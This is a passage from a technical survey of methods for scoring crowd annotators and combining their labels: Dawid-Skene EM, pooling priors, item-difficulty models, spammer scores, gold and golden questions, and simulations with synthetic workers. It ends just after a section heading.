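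Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter (2024), in *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty*, rule out the swapped solution for yes-or-no items by requiring each annotator's sensitivity to exceed one minus their specificity, which means that each annotator must be more likely to answer "yes" when the true label is "yes" than when it is "no". Like the assumption that everyone beats chance, this is stricter than necessary. If someone misreads the instructions and reverses their answers, the model can at best treat those answers as uninformative.

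Some starting points don't work. If every label starts with the same probability on every item, step 2 gives each annotator a confusion matrix with identical rows. Step 3 then returns the same equal probabilities, so further iterations change nothing.

A simple remedy for poor starting points is to run EM from many different ones and keep the solution with the highest likelihood. Spectral methods instead calculate a good starting point directly. *Spectral Methods meet EM* divides the annotators into three groups and measures how answers vary together across each pair of groups and across all three. It uses these measurements to estimate an average confusion matrix for each group, then a matrix for each annotator, which EM refines. This is like the calculation for three annotators with several labels, but with groups in place of annotators. With enough annotators and items, the refined estimates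 are provably close to the best that any method could achieve. Forty-five patients and five anaesthetists are probably too few for the spectral step to be reliable, so running EM from many random starts would be better.

### Annotators with few labels

An annotator who labels two items and gets both right has an estimated accuracy of 100%, and EM then gives their next vote enormous weight. A prior prevents this. For example, a prior equivalent to eight labels at 60% accuracy lowers the estimate to (4.8 + 2)/(8 + 2) = 68%.

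But 60% is only a guess about annotators in general. A pooling prior, also called a hierarchical prior, uses the typical accuracy and spread estimated from all the annotators in the data. If the others average about 85%, a prior with the same weight of eight labels gives the newcomer an estimated accuracy of (6.8 + 2)/10 = 88%. For someone who got 190 of 200 items right, the same prior changes the estimate only from 95% to 94.6%.

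Pullin and colleagues describe the pooled model as a compromise between estimating a separate confusion matrix for each annotator and using one matrix for everyone. They implement a 2018 version by Paun and colleagues, which estimates the average and standard deviation of each matrix entry across annotators. If annotators are very similar, the standard deviation is small and the model pulls each person's matrix strongly towards the average. If they differ a lot, the model relies mostly on each person's own record.

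Carpenter (2011), in *A Hierarchical Bayesian Model of Crowdsourced Relevance Coding*, used pooling priors for crowd workers' sensitivity and specificity in judging whether documents were relevant to a search topic. The model let the share of relevant documents vary by topic and fixed the true label for documents with known answers.

Pooling relies on annotators being somewhat alike. If a crowd contains both careful people and people who click at random, the average describes neither group well, and pooling will overestimate the accuracy of a newcomer who clicks at random until there are enough labels to correct the estimate.

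### Items of unequal difficulty

All the hard items in the previous section had the same true label, so confusion matrices correct the one-coin model's overestimate there. They don't help if half the "yes" items and half the "no" items are hard. In that case, the Dawid-Skene method estimates 86% accuracy for three annotators who are always right on easy items and 60% accurate on hard ones, but their true accuracy is 80%.

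The method also becomes too confident about the labels. When all three annotators agree, it puts the probability of a mistake at 0.4%. In fact, they agree on the right label for 60.8% of the items and on the wrong one for 3.2%, so 5% of their unanimous labels are wrong.

The anaesthetists' data contain a hint of this problem. The first anaesthetist made five errors in the 15 grades they gave to grade-3 patients, and all five were on the same two patients. If the errors had fallen at random, this would happen only about 2% of the time. The anaesthetist may well have found those two patients' forms misleading each time, but the model treats the repeated grades as independent evidence. The model otherwise fits well. Under the estimated error rates, all seven grades should match for about 14 patients, and they did for 16.

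GLAD, a model for yes-or-no items that Whitehill and colleagues published in 2009, gives each annotator an ability $a$ and each item a positive easiness $b$. The probability of a correct label is $1/(1+e^{-ab})$. An annotator with an ability of 2 is right 88% of the time on an item with an easiness of 1, and 55% of the time on an item with an easiness of 0.1. The probability approaches 50% as items get harder, so GLAD cannot describe an item that most competent annotators get wrong.

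Han and colleagues' model can describe such items. It borrows from the theory of educational testing, in which some exam questions are harder than others and some are easier to guess. The probability of a correct label is

$$g + (1-g)\,\frac{1}{1+e^{-d(a-b)}}$$

Here $a$ is the annotator's ability, with one value for "yes" items and another for "no" items, and $b$ is the item's difficulty. The discrimination $d$ is how sharply the item separates good annotators from poor ones, and $g$ is the chance of guessing right. With $d = 1$ and no guessing, an annotator with an ability of 2 is right 88% of the time when the difficulty is 0, 50% when it is 2 and 12% when it is 4. If every item has the same difficulty and discrimination and nobody guesses, the model reduces to Dawid and Skene's.

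The researchers tested the model on two datasets. In one, the same five dentists judged thousands of X-rays for early tooth decay. In the other, crowd workers judged whether one sentence follows from another. The researchers simulated new labels from each fitted model and compared the vote counts for items and annotators with the real ones. They also measured how well the models predicted labels left out of the fit. They conclude that the Dawid-Skene model fails to capture the distribution of real ratings.

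This is good evidence that difficulty matters, since thousands of X-rays give the comparison plenty of data. However, both tests measure how well a model reproduces the votes, and a model can do that well and still infer the wrong true labels. The full model also adds three numbers for each X-ray, which has only five votes. If four dentists see decay and one doesn't, the one may be wrong, or the X-ray may be of a kind that misleads most dentists. We can't tell which from the votes on that X-ray alone, so the answer depends on the other X-rays and on the priors.

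### Biased annotators and spammers

Pullin and colleagues also fitted the Dawid-Skene model to the dental data. The first four dentists were highly accurate on healthy teeth but missed more of the decay. The fifth was much better at recognising decay than at recognising healthy teeth. When the first four all judged a tooth healthy, the fifth saw decay 30% of the time. When only the third of them saw decay, the fifth agreed 73% of the time, so the fifth dentist's answers clearly depend on the tooth.

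A spammer, whose answers don't depend on the item, has a confusion matrix with identical rows. If an annotator answers "yes" 90% of the time whatever the true label, their "yes" vote multiplies the odds that the true label is "yes" by 0.9/0.9 = 1. The vote has no effect, so the method doesn't need a separate rule to exclude spammers.

In 2011, Raykar and Yu, in *Ranking annotators for crowdsourced labeling tasks*, turned this into a score. For yes-or-no items it is the square of the sum from the first section:

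$$S = (\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1)^2$$

A perfect annotator scores 1. Squaring gives the same score to an annotator who is always wrong, because reversing their answers recovers the true labels. It also keeps the score the same if the algorithm reaches the swapped solution.

Suppose only 10% of items are truly "yes", and a biased annotator has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 50%. Someone who always answers "no" is again more accurate, at 90% against 54.5%, but has a spammer score of 0, while the biased annotator scores 0.20. A "yes" from the biased annotator is weak evidence, but a "no" cuts the odds that the true answer is "yes" to a tenth of what they were.

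For $K$ labels, Raykar and Yu compare every pair of rows in the confusion matrix:

$$S = \frac{1}{K(K-1)} \sum_{c<c'} \sum_k \left(\theta_{ck} - \theta_{c'k}\right)^2$$

This formula gives 0.73 for anaesthetist 2 and 0.51 for anaesthetist 3 when applied to the counts in the table of anaesthetists, although both are 78% accurate. Anaesthetist 2's grades better distinguish patients with different true grades. The score weights every true grade equally, however rare, so much of the gap comes from the eight patients with grades 3 and 4.

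To allow for such small numbers, Raykar and Yu recompute the score on 100 bootstrap samples, drawn from the data with replacement. They rank annotators by the lower end of the 95% interval, so someone with few labels can't reach the top by luck. They also ran a simulation with 500 items, ten good annotators, ten spammers and ten malicious annotators who tended to give the wrong label. The ten spammers ranked last, and the malicious annotators were mixed in with the good ones.

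A project can use the score to identify annotators whose labels carry information, but the score doesn't account for some mistakes being worse than others. Raykar and Yu acknowledge that this is handled better by an earlier score from Ipeirotis and colleagues, which is based on the expected severity of the errors that remain after correcting for bias.

Finding the spammers also doesn't guarantee that the method can score the other annotators. On the ten web pages from the first section, EM starts with a probability of 1 that pages 1 to 5 contain profanity and 2/3 for pages 6 to 10. In the first round, it correctly gives B and C, who always answer "yes", a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 0%. Their votes then have no effect, so A is the only source of information. The probabilities for pages 6 to 10 stay at 2/3 in every later round, and A's estimated sensitivity stays at 60%, although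 A recognised five of the six pages with profanity (83%).

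## Scoring annotators with a few known answers

An organiser who knows the correct answers to some items, called gold items, can estimate an annotator's accuracy as the share of those items the annotator gets right. Someone who gets 16 of 20 right has an estimated accuracy of 80%. Other annotators' mistakes can't distort this estimate, but with only 20 items it is imprecise. Its standard error is $\sqrt{0.8 \times 0.2/20}$, or about nine percentage points, and the 95% Wilson interval runs from 58% to 92%.

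Suppose a project wants to keep annotators who are 85% accurate and drop those who are 75% accurate, so it sets a pass mark of 80%.

| Gold items | Pass mark | 75% annotators who pass | 85% annotators who fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 16 | 41% | 17% |
| 50 | 40 | 26% | 12% |
| 100 | 80 | 15% | 7% |
| 200 | 160 | 6% | 2% |

Reducing both kinds of mistake to roughly 5% takes about 170 gold items. Estimating a confusion matrix takes more, because each row needs its own gold items. If one item in ten is truly "yes", a random set of 100 gold items contains only about ten for estimating sensitivity, and the standard error is back up to 13 points for an annotator with 80% sensitivity.

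Rough scores can still be useful for combining labels. *Fine-tuning Vision Classifiers On A Budget* (Kumar, Sandler and Varshavskaya, 2024) scores annotators on a small gold set, then applies Bayes' rule to their yes-or-no votes on other items. This is one step of the Dawid-Skene method, with the accuracies fixed. The method stops collecting labels for an item once its most probable label passes a chosen confidence level, or after five labels. In simulations with annotators who were 80% to 100% accurate, it used an average of 2.75 labels per item and had an error rate of 0.83%, compared with 0.86% for a majority vote of five. With annotators who were 60% to 90% accurate, it used an average of 4.07 labels per item and had an error rate of 9.3%, compared with 10.4% for the majority vote.

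One weakness is that the accuracy estimate is the raw share of correct answers, without a prior. An annotator who is 95% accurate has a 36% chance of getting all 20 gold items right and being scored as 100% accurate. Kumar and colleagues also leave labels on gold items out of the labelling budget, although annotators usually need to be paid for those too.

### How many questions to spend on scoring

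In 2013, Liu, Steyvers and Ihler, in *Scoring Workers in Crowdsourcing*, asked how many gold items to use when each one takes the place of a useful label. They study numerical estimates, such as prices, rather than yes-or-no labels. In their simplest model, a worker's answer is the true value plus the worker's personal bias plus random noise:

$$x_{ij} = \mu_i + b_j + \text{noise}$$

Each worker answers $\ell$ questions, of which $k$ are control items (the paper's term for gold items) and the other $\ell - k$ are target items, whose values are to be estimated.

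The two-stage method scores first and aggregates second. It estimates each worker's bias as their average error on the control items, subtracts this bias from their other answers, and averages the corrected answers for each target item. If $r$ workers answer each target item and the noise has variance $\sigma^2$, the expected squared error is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{r}\left(1 + \frac{1}{k}\right)$$

The $1/k$ term comes from the error in the estimated biases. Adding control items reduces this error but also reduces $r$, because workers have fewer questions left for the targets. The best compromise is about $\sqrt{\ell}$ control items.

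For workers who answer 100 questions each, the exact optimum is nine control items. The squared error is then 22% higher than if the project already knew every bias and needed no control items. With one control item or with 50, it would be about twice as high as in that ideal case. The nine control items use up nine labels, and the remaining uncertainty about the workers increases the error as much as losing another nine would. If workers differ in how noisy they are as well as in their biases, the rule becomes $\sqrt{3\ell}$, which gives about 15 control items in this example after a small correction.

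The joint method uses all the answers to estimate the biases and the true values together. If two workers price the same 50 products, comparing their answers shows the difference between their biases, even if nobody knows the true prices. But if every worker's bias were $5 higher and every true price $5 lower, the answers would be exactly the same. The control items are needed only to fix this common level, and every worker's control answers help to estimate it. With $n$ target items and the same number of workers, the best number of control items per worker is about $\ell/\sqrt{n}$. If each worker answers $\ell = 100$ questions, about five should be control items when there are 400 targets, and about one when there are 10,000.

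The joint method depends more on its model, though. Liu, Steyvers and Ihler simulated biased workers and then analysed their answers with a model that assumed no bias. The two-stage method still needed about as many control items as the theory predicted. The joint method needed almost half of all questions to be control items, and even then it was significantly less accurate than the two-stage method. They recommend the joint method with very few control items if the model fits well, and the two-stage method or a better model if it doesn't.

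They also tested the rules on two real datasets: 155 students' estimates of the prices of 80 household items, and 386 people's predictions of the point differences in 245 American football games. For the football games, they used professional bookmakers' point spreads as the true values. The predicted number of control items was close to the best number for football and too low for prices, although the shortfall made little difference to the error.

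Every student tended to underestimate the prices. A few actual prices would reveal this bias, which comparing the students' answers with each other could not. The football forecasters shared no such bias, but some were noisier than others, so the best model for one dataset was a poor choice for the other.

The square-root rule doesn't carry over directly to yes-or-no labels. In the numerical model, doubling the number of workers per item halves the squared error. When independent annotators vote on a yes-or-no item, the chance of a wrong majority falls roughly exponentially with the number of votes, so the balance between control and target items can differ.

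### Known answers inside the Dawid-Skene method

Gold items fit easily into the Dawid-Skene method. The EM algorithm keeps the probability of a gold item's known label at 1 in every round, so the annotators' answers on that item count fully towards the correct row of their confusion matrices.

A handful of gold items is enough to rule out the mirror solution. Suppose three annotators label five gold items and get 12 of the 15 answers right. If everyone is 80% accurate in one solution and 20% accurate in the other, each correct gold answer multiplies the odds of the first solution by 0.8/0.2 = 4, and each wrong one divides them by 4. Together, the 15 answers multiply the odds by $4^{12-3} = 4^9$, or about 260,000. With more than two labels, the gold items have to cover enough of the labels to match each estimated class to its label.

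Gold items can also show that most of the crowd is biased. In the example of the ten web pages, which only A read, EM was stuck at a 2/3 probability of profanity on pages 6 to 10. Suppose the organiser knows that page 9 contains no profanity. A was right about this page, so A's "no" on pages 6, 7, 8 and 10 becomes more credible. Each round of EM multiplies the probability of profanity on those four pages by 0.8, so it approaches zero. A's estimated accuracy rises to 100%, and B's and C's fall to 50%. The true figures are 90% for A and 60% for B and C.

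So one gold item is enough to overturn the majority, but the correction goes slightly too far, because A was wrong about page 6. If the organiser also knew that page 6 contains profanity, A's "no" would be right on one gold page and wrong on another. EM would then give pages 7, 8 and 10 a 50% probability of containing profanity. All the evidence about those pages comes from the gold items, and two are too few to estimate reliably how often A misses profanity.

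A few gold items also can't correct for a model that fits badly. In the previous section's example with easy and hard items, the Dawid-Skene method overestimated accuracy by six points. Adding 20 gold items to 1,000 unlabelled ones would barely change the estimate, because they would make up only 2% of the data. Scoring annotators separately on the gold items is therefore worthwhile too. With about 400 gold items, that score would have a standard error of two points, small enough to detect a six-point discrepancy.

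### Experts who never see the same case

Two tax auditors, or two doctors, usually handle different cases, so there is no agreement rate to calculate. The correct answers are also expensive to obtain. *A Machine Learning Framework for Assessing Experts' Decision Quality* (Dong, Saar-Tsechansky and Geva, 2025) presents MDE-HYB, a method for this situation that uses machine learning to combine the experts' many past decisions with the few cases that have known answers. The method first appeared in the 2021 paper *A Machine Learning Framework Towards Transparency in Experts' Decision Quality*.

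A simple calculation, different from their algorithm, shows how past decisions can help. Suppose a program that predicts whether tax claims are fraudulent is right on 80% of the claims with known answers, which gives it a skill of 0.6. An auditor has decided 1,000 other claims and agrees with the program on 72% of them. If the auditor's errors are independent of the program's, the program can serve as the second annotator in the equation for two annotators. The auditor's skill is then (2 × 0.72 − 1)/0.6 = 0.73, which corresponds to an accuracy of 87%.

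The sampling error from those 1,000 decisions is 2.4 points. To match that with gold items alone, the organiser would need about 200 for this auditor and another 200 for each of the others. With the program, the organiser has to score only the program, and only once. If its accuracy is really 76% or 84% instead of 80%, the estimates for all better-than-chance auditors shift in the same direction, so their ranking stays the same even though the estimates are wrong.

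The weakest assumption is that errors are independent. A program that learns from the auditors' own decisions will also learn their common mistakes. If most auditors overlook a certain kind of fraud, the program will overlook it too, and an auditor who catches it will look less accurate. Experts may also get cases of different difficulty, so the best doctor in a hospital could have a low accuracy because she sees only the hardest patients.

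Dong and colleagues tested MDE-HYB on real cases with simulated experts and on decisions by real workers. They report that it outperformed the alternatives across domains, levels of expert quality and amounts of ground truth. The gains should be largest when ground truth is scarcest, because scores from gold items alone are then least precise. For an expert who is 80% accurate, such a score has a standard error of 18 percentage points with five known answers, nine with 20 and four with 100.

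According to *Picking the Right Doctor?*, the Texas McCombs business school's account of the work, the tests included sales tax audits and judgements of whether film reviews were positive. MDE-HYB matched or beat every competing method, with errors up to 95% lower. In a test on medical diagnoses, its estimates of misdiagnosis rates were 41% more accurate than another algorithm's. These figures are relative, and a 95% reduction matters much more when an error falls from 20 points to one than when it falls from two points to 0.1.

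### Golden questions for preference labels

Gold items are harder to find for preference labels. In one dataset, annotators choose between two competent summaries of the history of the bed, and careful people could prefer either.

*How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) models an annotator who reads carefully on a share $\eta$ of the comparisons and chooses at random on the rest. When reading carefully, the annotator prefers each answer with the same probability as a random member of the wider population. Suppose that on each item, 60% of people prefer the first answer, and the organiser treats that answer as correct. An annotator who always reads carefully chooses it 60% of the time, and one who reads carefully on 80% of the items chooses it 58% of the time. Telling these two annotators apart, with a 5% chance of mistaking either one for the other, would take about 6,500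 such items. If 95% of people prefer the first answer, the rates are 95% and 86%, and about 110 items are enough.

Real comparisons are often close calls. Liu, Wang and colleagues calculated a lower limit on the number of labels an expert would have to check per annotator, even if the expert knew how the population would vote on every item. On three of four datasets, it took 100 to 500 checks to reduce the risk of error to a reasonable level. They argue that this is impractical for someone who labels about 1,000 comparisons a week, because a company that could afford so much expert time could have the experts do the labelling.

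An alternative is to show annotators some comparisons twice and count how often they make the same choice. This works even when annotators disagree, since it compares each annotator only with themselves. But it measures consistency rather than accuracy, so an annotator who always picks the longer answer would get a perfect score.

Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, look instead for comparisons that have a clear answer. They use a reward model to estimate, for each pair of answers, the probability $\hat p$ that people prefer the first. An item's certainty is $2\,|\hat p - 1/2|$, which is 0 for an even split and 1 for a certain preference. The most certain items become the golden questions, which Liu, Cai and colleagues suggest having experts check before use.

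On most of the six datasets tested, the reward model matched more than 90% of the existing labels among the 10% of items it was most certain about. This supports the selection method, but the certainty is that of a model trained on earlier preferences. If annotators share a bias with the model, such as favoring confident-sounding answers, they could score well on the golden questions because of it. The golden questions are also easier than the average item by design, so the score is better evidence of attention than of accuracy on the whole dataset.

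Golden questions have to look like ordinary ones. An annotator who recognises them can answer them carefully and flip a coin for each of the rest, getting a perfect score but only 50% accuracy on the other labels. Liu, Cai and colleagues suggest using between a few tens and about a hundred golden questions, because annotators can more easily identify and exploit a smaller set.

Openly marked gold items can help improve annotators' work, whereas hidden ones measure what annotators do when they don't know anyone is checking. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* studies tasks such as marking objects in images, where annotators can put in more or less effort. Showing annotators gold items as feedback both at the start and regularly afterwards sustained quality better than either alone, and warnings and bonuses improved it further.

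Bonuses also change the statistics, because annotators adjust their effort in response. In Liu, Cai and colleagues' analysis, a company pays a base wage plus a bonus if the annotator's score on $n$ golden questions passes a threshold. If the annotator's effort were fixed at a level above the threshold, the chance of wrongly withholding the bonus would fall exponentially as $n$ grew. But annotators would rather work less, and one who is almost sure to pass can reduce their effort with little risk of losing the bonus. The annotator's best choice of effort therefore moves towards the threshold, where passing still depends partly on luck.

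If the company adjusts the threshold and the bonus to keep effort at the level it wants, the variance of the pass-or-fail result shrinks only in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n \log n}$. Going from 25 to 100 golden questions would cut it by a factor of about 2.4. This variance costs the company money because the model assumes that annotators dislike risk and want compensation for it. Liu, Wang and colleagues find that pay that rises steadily with the score does better in their version of the model. The company's loss, compared with observing effort directly, then shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, so four times as many golden questions cut it to a quarter.

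Liu, Cai and colleagues also ran an experiment with 90 annotators on Prolific, a website that recruits people for studies. Each person chose the safer of two answers in nine comparisons, two of which were golden questions, and earned a bonus for getting both golden questions right. Half of the annotators saw golden questions that looked ordinary, while the other half saw the same two questions with an added instruction to select a particular response.

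Annotators who got both ordinary-looking questions right were 92.2% accurate on the other seven comparisons, and the rest were 81.1% accurate. With the instructed questions, the figures were 90.3% and 83.3%. The researchers take the larger gap with the ordinary-looking questions, 11 points versus seven, as evidence that hidden golden questions are better at identifying good annotators.

The evidence for this is weak. With 45 people per group and seven comparisons each, each gap has a standard error of about four points or more, so a four-point difference between the gaps could easily be chance. One instructed question, about making a former partner feel bad, was also flawed because it told annotators to select the harmful response, although the task was to choose the safer one. Some people may have failed that check because they were following the main instructions. The 11-point gap is harder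 to attribute to chance, and it suggests that even two hidden questions give some information about an annotator. However, the researchers chose the other seven comparisons to have fairly clear answers too, so the experiment can't show whether people who pass golden questions are any better at judging close calls.

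## Testing estimators on synthetic workers

Nobody knows a real annotator's exact accuracy. Even 100 gold items leave a standard error of four percentage points for someone who is 80% accurate, so if an estimator disagrees with the gold score by three points, either could be wrong. A synthetic worker is a simulated annotator whose accuracy the experimenter sets, so the experimenter can calculate the exact error of any estimate. *An Active Learning Approach for Jointly Estimating Worker Performance and Annotation Reliability* (Zhao, Zhang and Sukthankar, 2018) used simulated workers because the skill of real ones is so hard to determine.

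A typical experiment has five steps:

1. Choose an accuracy for each worker, often by drawing it at random from a range such as 60% to 90%.
2. Give each item a random true label and generate the votes. A worker with 80% accuracy votes for the true label with a probability of 0.8.
3. Hide the accuracies and the true labels, and run each estimator on the votes alone.
4. Compare the estimates with the accuracies from step 1.
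5. Repeat everything many times with new random numbers, since any estimator can be lucky once.

If a worker's true accuracy is $a$ and the estimate in run $r$ of $R$ is $\hat a_r$, the two most common measures of error are

$$\text{bias} = \frac{1}{R}\sum_r (\hat a_r - a), \qquad \text{RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{R}\sum_r (\hat a_r - a)^2}$$

Bias is the average error, so overestimates and underestimates cancel out. The root mean squared error (RMSE) counts both the bias and the scatter from run to run. Suppose three independent annotators, each 80% accurate, label 1,000 yes-or-no items. Scoring them against the majority gives each an estimated accuracy of 84% on average, with a standard deviation of 1.2 points, so the bias is four points and the RMSE is 4.2 points. The agreement equations for three annotators have almost no bias but more scatter, and their RMSE is 1.9 points.

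Rank correlation measures whether an estimator puts the workers in the right order. An estimator that scores everyone six points too high still has a perfect rank correlation of 1. It can be used to pick the best workers, but not to decide who is above 80%. For estimators that give intervals, experimenters also measure coverage, the share of runs in which the interval contains the true value. For a sound 95% interval, the standard error of the measured coverage is 2.2 points with 100 runs and 0.7 points with 1,000, so even with 1,000 runs a result of 94% is no cause for concern.

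### Triangular estimation

Bonald and Combes used simulations to compare their method, triangular estimation, with several rivals. They also tried the methods on real labels, but they could measure errors in estimated skill only on synthetic workers, because they had no information about the real annotators' reliability.

For each pair of annotators $i$ and $j$, the method takes the items both have labelled and calculates $C_{ij}$, twice their agreement rate minus one, which estimates the product of their skills. To score annotator $k$, the method looks through all pairs of other annotators, picks the pair with the largest $|C_{ij}|$, and calculates

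$$|\hat\theta_k| = \sqrt{\left|\frac{C_{ik}\,C_{jk}}{C_{ij}}\right|}$$

This is the three-annotator formula, with the partners chosen to keep the denominator as far from zero as possible. Two partners who almost always disagree are therefore as useful as two who almost always agree.

A second step estimates the sign of each annotator's skill. For annotator $k$, the method sums $C_{ik}$ over every other annotator $i$ and adds $\hat\theta_k^2$, which estimates $k$'s skill times the total skill of the crowd. If the crowd's total skill is positive, this product has the same sign as $k$'s skill. An estimate close to zero could easily have the wrong sign by chance, so the method uses it only for the annotator whose estimate is furthest from zero. Every other annotator gets the same sign as that annotator if the two agree more than half the time, and the opposite sign otherwise.

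Unlike EM, the method does not iterate. It stores two running totals for each pair of annotators, or 2,450 totals for 50 annotators, and can update them as answers arrive.

Bonald and Combes prove that triangular estimation is minimax optimal, which is a guarantee about the worst case. The result covers crowds in which every annotator has two partners with a typical skill of at least $a$ and everyone's skills add up to at least $b$. For any method, some crowd of this kind requires a certain minimum number of items to reach a given precision. Triangular estimation needs at most a constant multiple of that number for every such crowd, apart from a factor that grows with the logarithm of the number of annotators.

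Part of this minimum comes from estimating the size of the skills and depends on $a$. The rest comes from estimating their signs and is proportional to $n/(a^2b^2)$ for $n$ annotators. Both parts quadruple if each annotator labels half as large a share of the items.

The constant can be enormous, though. Suppose 25 of 50 annotators are 95% accurate, the rest guess, and each labels a quarter of the items. With the constants in the proof, it takes about two billion items to guarantee with 95% confidence that every skill estimate is within 0.1 of the true value. In simulations of this crowd, 1,000 items were enough to combine the votes as well as if every annotator's skill were known. Simulations are therefore a much better guide to how many items a project needs, although the proof does show how the difficulty grows.

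### How the rival methods compared

Besides majority voting, the simulations included these rivals:

- Belief propagation, which Karger, Oh and Shah published in 2011, repeatedly updates a reliability score for each answer, using the same person's other answers and other people's answers to the same item. It outputs only final labels.
- Two spectral methods from Dalvi and colleagues (2013) read the skills off the main pattern, or leading eigenvector, in a matrix of how often each pair of annotators agrees.
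- An older spectral method from Ghosh and colleagues (2011) uses a matrix of how many annotators gave each pair of items the same label.
- Spectral EM calculates a starting point and then runs either one or ten rounds of the EM algorithm.

An "oracle" that knows the true skills and weights the votes accordingly gives the best result any method could achieve.

Every simulated crowd had 50 annotators, who each labelled a random quarter of the items. Bonald and Combes ran 1,000 simulations of each crowd:

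- **Half guessers.** Twenty-five annotators guess, and the other 25 all have a skill of 0.3 or 0.9 (65% or 95% accuracy). There are 1,000 items.
- **Three experts.** One annotator is perfect, two have a skill of 0.55 or 0.95, and 47 guess. There are 10,000 items.
- **Two liars.** Two annotators have a skill of 0.9 and two have a skill of −0.9, so they are wrong 95% of the time. The other 46 are slightly better than guessing, with skills that add up to 1 or to 7.1. There are 10,000 items.

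The first table shows each method's error in estimating the annotators' skills. This is the largest error for any annotator in a run, averaged over the runs. Halving it gives the error in accuracy.

| Crowd | Dalvi, first | Dalvi, second | Ghosh | EM, 1 round | EM, 10 rounds | Triangular |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half guessers, skill 0.3 | 0.200 | 0.131 | 0.146 | 0.100 | 0.041 | 0.134 |
| Half guessers, skill 0.9 | 0.274 | 0.265 | 0.271 | 0.022 | 0.022 | 0.038 |
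| Three experts, skill 0.55 | 0.551 | 0.459 | 0.479 | 0.045 | 0.044 | 0.050 |
| Three experts, skill 0.95 | 0.528 | 0.522 | 0.541 | 0.034 | 0.033 | 0.039 |
| Two liars, total skill 1 | 0.253 | 0.222 | 0.256 | 0.533 | 0.389 | 0.061 |
| Two liars, total skill 7.1 | 0.105 | 0.075 | 0.085 | 0.437 | 0.030 | 0.045 |

Ten rounds of EM gave the best estimates for five of the six crowds. In the other crowd, which had two liars and very little skill among the rest, EM often started from a bad point and rated the liars as the experts. Triangular estimation was far better there and only slightly worse than EM in most other cases. Bonald and Combes suggest starting EM from the triangular estimates.

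Some errors in the table are too small to match what Bonald and Combes describe. In the half-guessers crowd, each annotator labels about 250 items. Even with the full answer key, the measured skill of someone who guesses on 250 items has a standard deviation of 0.06, and the largest error among 25 such people would average about 0.14, yet the table has errors as low as 0.022 for this crowd. Perhaps the simulations used more items than the paper states. The order of the methods is therefore more reliable than the size of the errors.

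The second table shows the percentage of wrong final labels after each method combined the votes.

| Crowd | Oracle | Majority | Belief prop. | Dalvi, first | Dalvi, second | Ghosh | EM, 1 round | EM, 10 rounds | Triangular |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half guessers, skill 0.3 | 22.7 | 29.8 | 22.8 | 40.2 | 39.8 | 37.4 | 25.1 | 22.8 | 25.0 |
| Half guessers, skill 0.9 | 0.4 | 4.6 | 0.4 | 21.7 | 21.8 | 20.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
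| Three experts, skill 0.55 | 28.4 | 44.1 | 29.2 | 49.6 | 49.7 | 49.5 | 28.4 | 28.5 | 28.4 |
| Three experts, skill 0.95 | 21.9 | 41.9 | 22.0 | 49.5 | 49.6 | 48.3 | 21.9 | 21.9 | 21.9 |
| Two liars, total skill 1 | 18.1 | 47.2 | 18.5 | 44.3 | 45.5 | 38.6 | 38.8 | 40.4 | 19.2 |
| Two liars, total skill 7.1 | 12.6 | 31.5 | 13.3 | 26.6 | 28.4 | 20.7 | 25.8 | 12.7 | 12.8 |

Good labels don't require very accurate skill estimates. With half guessers and a skill of 0.3, the triangular method's largest skill error was more than three times that of ten rounds of EM, but its label error rate was only 2.2 percentage points higher. Methods can even rank differently in the two tables. With two liars and a total skill of 1, the second Dalvi method estimated skills better than EM but produced more wrong labels. A benchmark that scores only final labels therefore can't show which method is best for deciding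 whom to pay or dismiss.

The crowds with three experts and two liars come from Bonald and Combes's proof, where they are the hardest cases for any method. This makes them useful for finding weaknesses, but a real project is unlikely to have two workers who are almost always wrong and 46 who are barely better than chance. The simulated workers also follow the one-coin model exactly, with independent errors and equally common labels.

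### Kinds of synthetic worker

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2013), in *An Evaluation of Aggregation Techniques in Crowdsourcing*, used a more varied crowd. They drew each worker's sensitivity and specificity at random from a range that depends on the type of worker:

| Type | Behaviour | Sensitivity and specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | Almost always right | Both 0.9 to 1 |
| Normal worker | Makes occasional mistakes | Both 0.6 to 0.9 |
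| Sloppy worker | Often wrong, but not on purpose | Both 0.1 to 0.4 |
| Random spammer | Answers at random | Both 0.4 to 0.6 |
| Uniform spammer | Gives the same answer every time | One 0.8 to 1, the other 0 to 0.2 |

The sloppy workers are an odd choice because they answer yes-or-no questions correctly only 10% to 40% of the time, which makes them statistically adversarial. Someone who knows little about such a question should be right about half the time.

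Other simulations include workers who deliberately give wrong answers. *Multicategory Crowdsourcing Accounting for Plurality in Worker Skill and Intention* (Kurve, Miller and Kesidis, 2013) describes two kinds of these adversaries. A simple adversary avoids the correct answer whenever they know it and guesses when they don't. A more sophisticated one answers easy items correctly to escape detection and gives wrong answers only on harder items. The paper's experiments include only the simple kind.

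Nguyen and colleagues compared seven ways of combining votes and scored only the final labels. They removed the sloppy workers, collected 20 answers per item, and raised the share of spammers from 5% to 40%. Random spammers did little harm because their votes mostly cancel out. Most methods lost no more than about ten points of accuracy.

Uniform spammers caused much more trouble for belief propagation and GLAD, the model with item difficulty. With only 5% uniform spammers, belief propagation was about 60% accurate and GLAD about 75%. Above 25%, both were close to guessing. The Dawid-Skene method and a two-coin version of it performed best, although majority voting was less than ten points behind even with 40% uniform spammers.

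The same belief propagation algorithm came close to the oracle in all of Bonald and Combes's simulated crowds. No worker in those crowds favoured one answer regardless of the item, so the simulations could not expose this weakness.

The mix of workers also affects how much Dawid-Skene gains over simpler methods. With the sloppy workers included, it beat both majority voting and filtering workers with gold items by 12 to 28 points on yes-or-no items. With four possible labels, its lead was under two points, because wrong votes were spread over three labels and rarely outnumbered the right ones.

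Much of the Dawid-Skene method's lead over majority voting on yes-or-no items probably came from workers who were usually wrong. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) tests this by simulating 12 annotators, two of them adversaries. With three labels per item, Dawid-Skene was 88.2% accurate and majority voting 81.2%. When mediocre annotators replaced the adversaries, the figures were 88.7% and 85.4%, so the lead shrank by more than half. A simpler method that weights votes by reliability was no better than majority voting with either group.

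### Simulated annotators on real items

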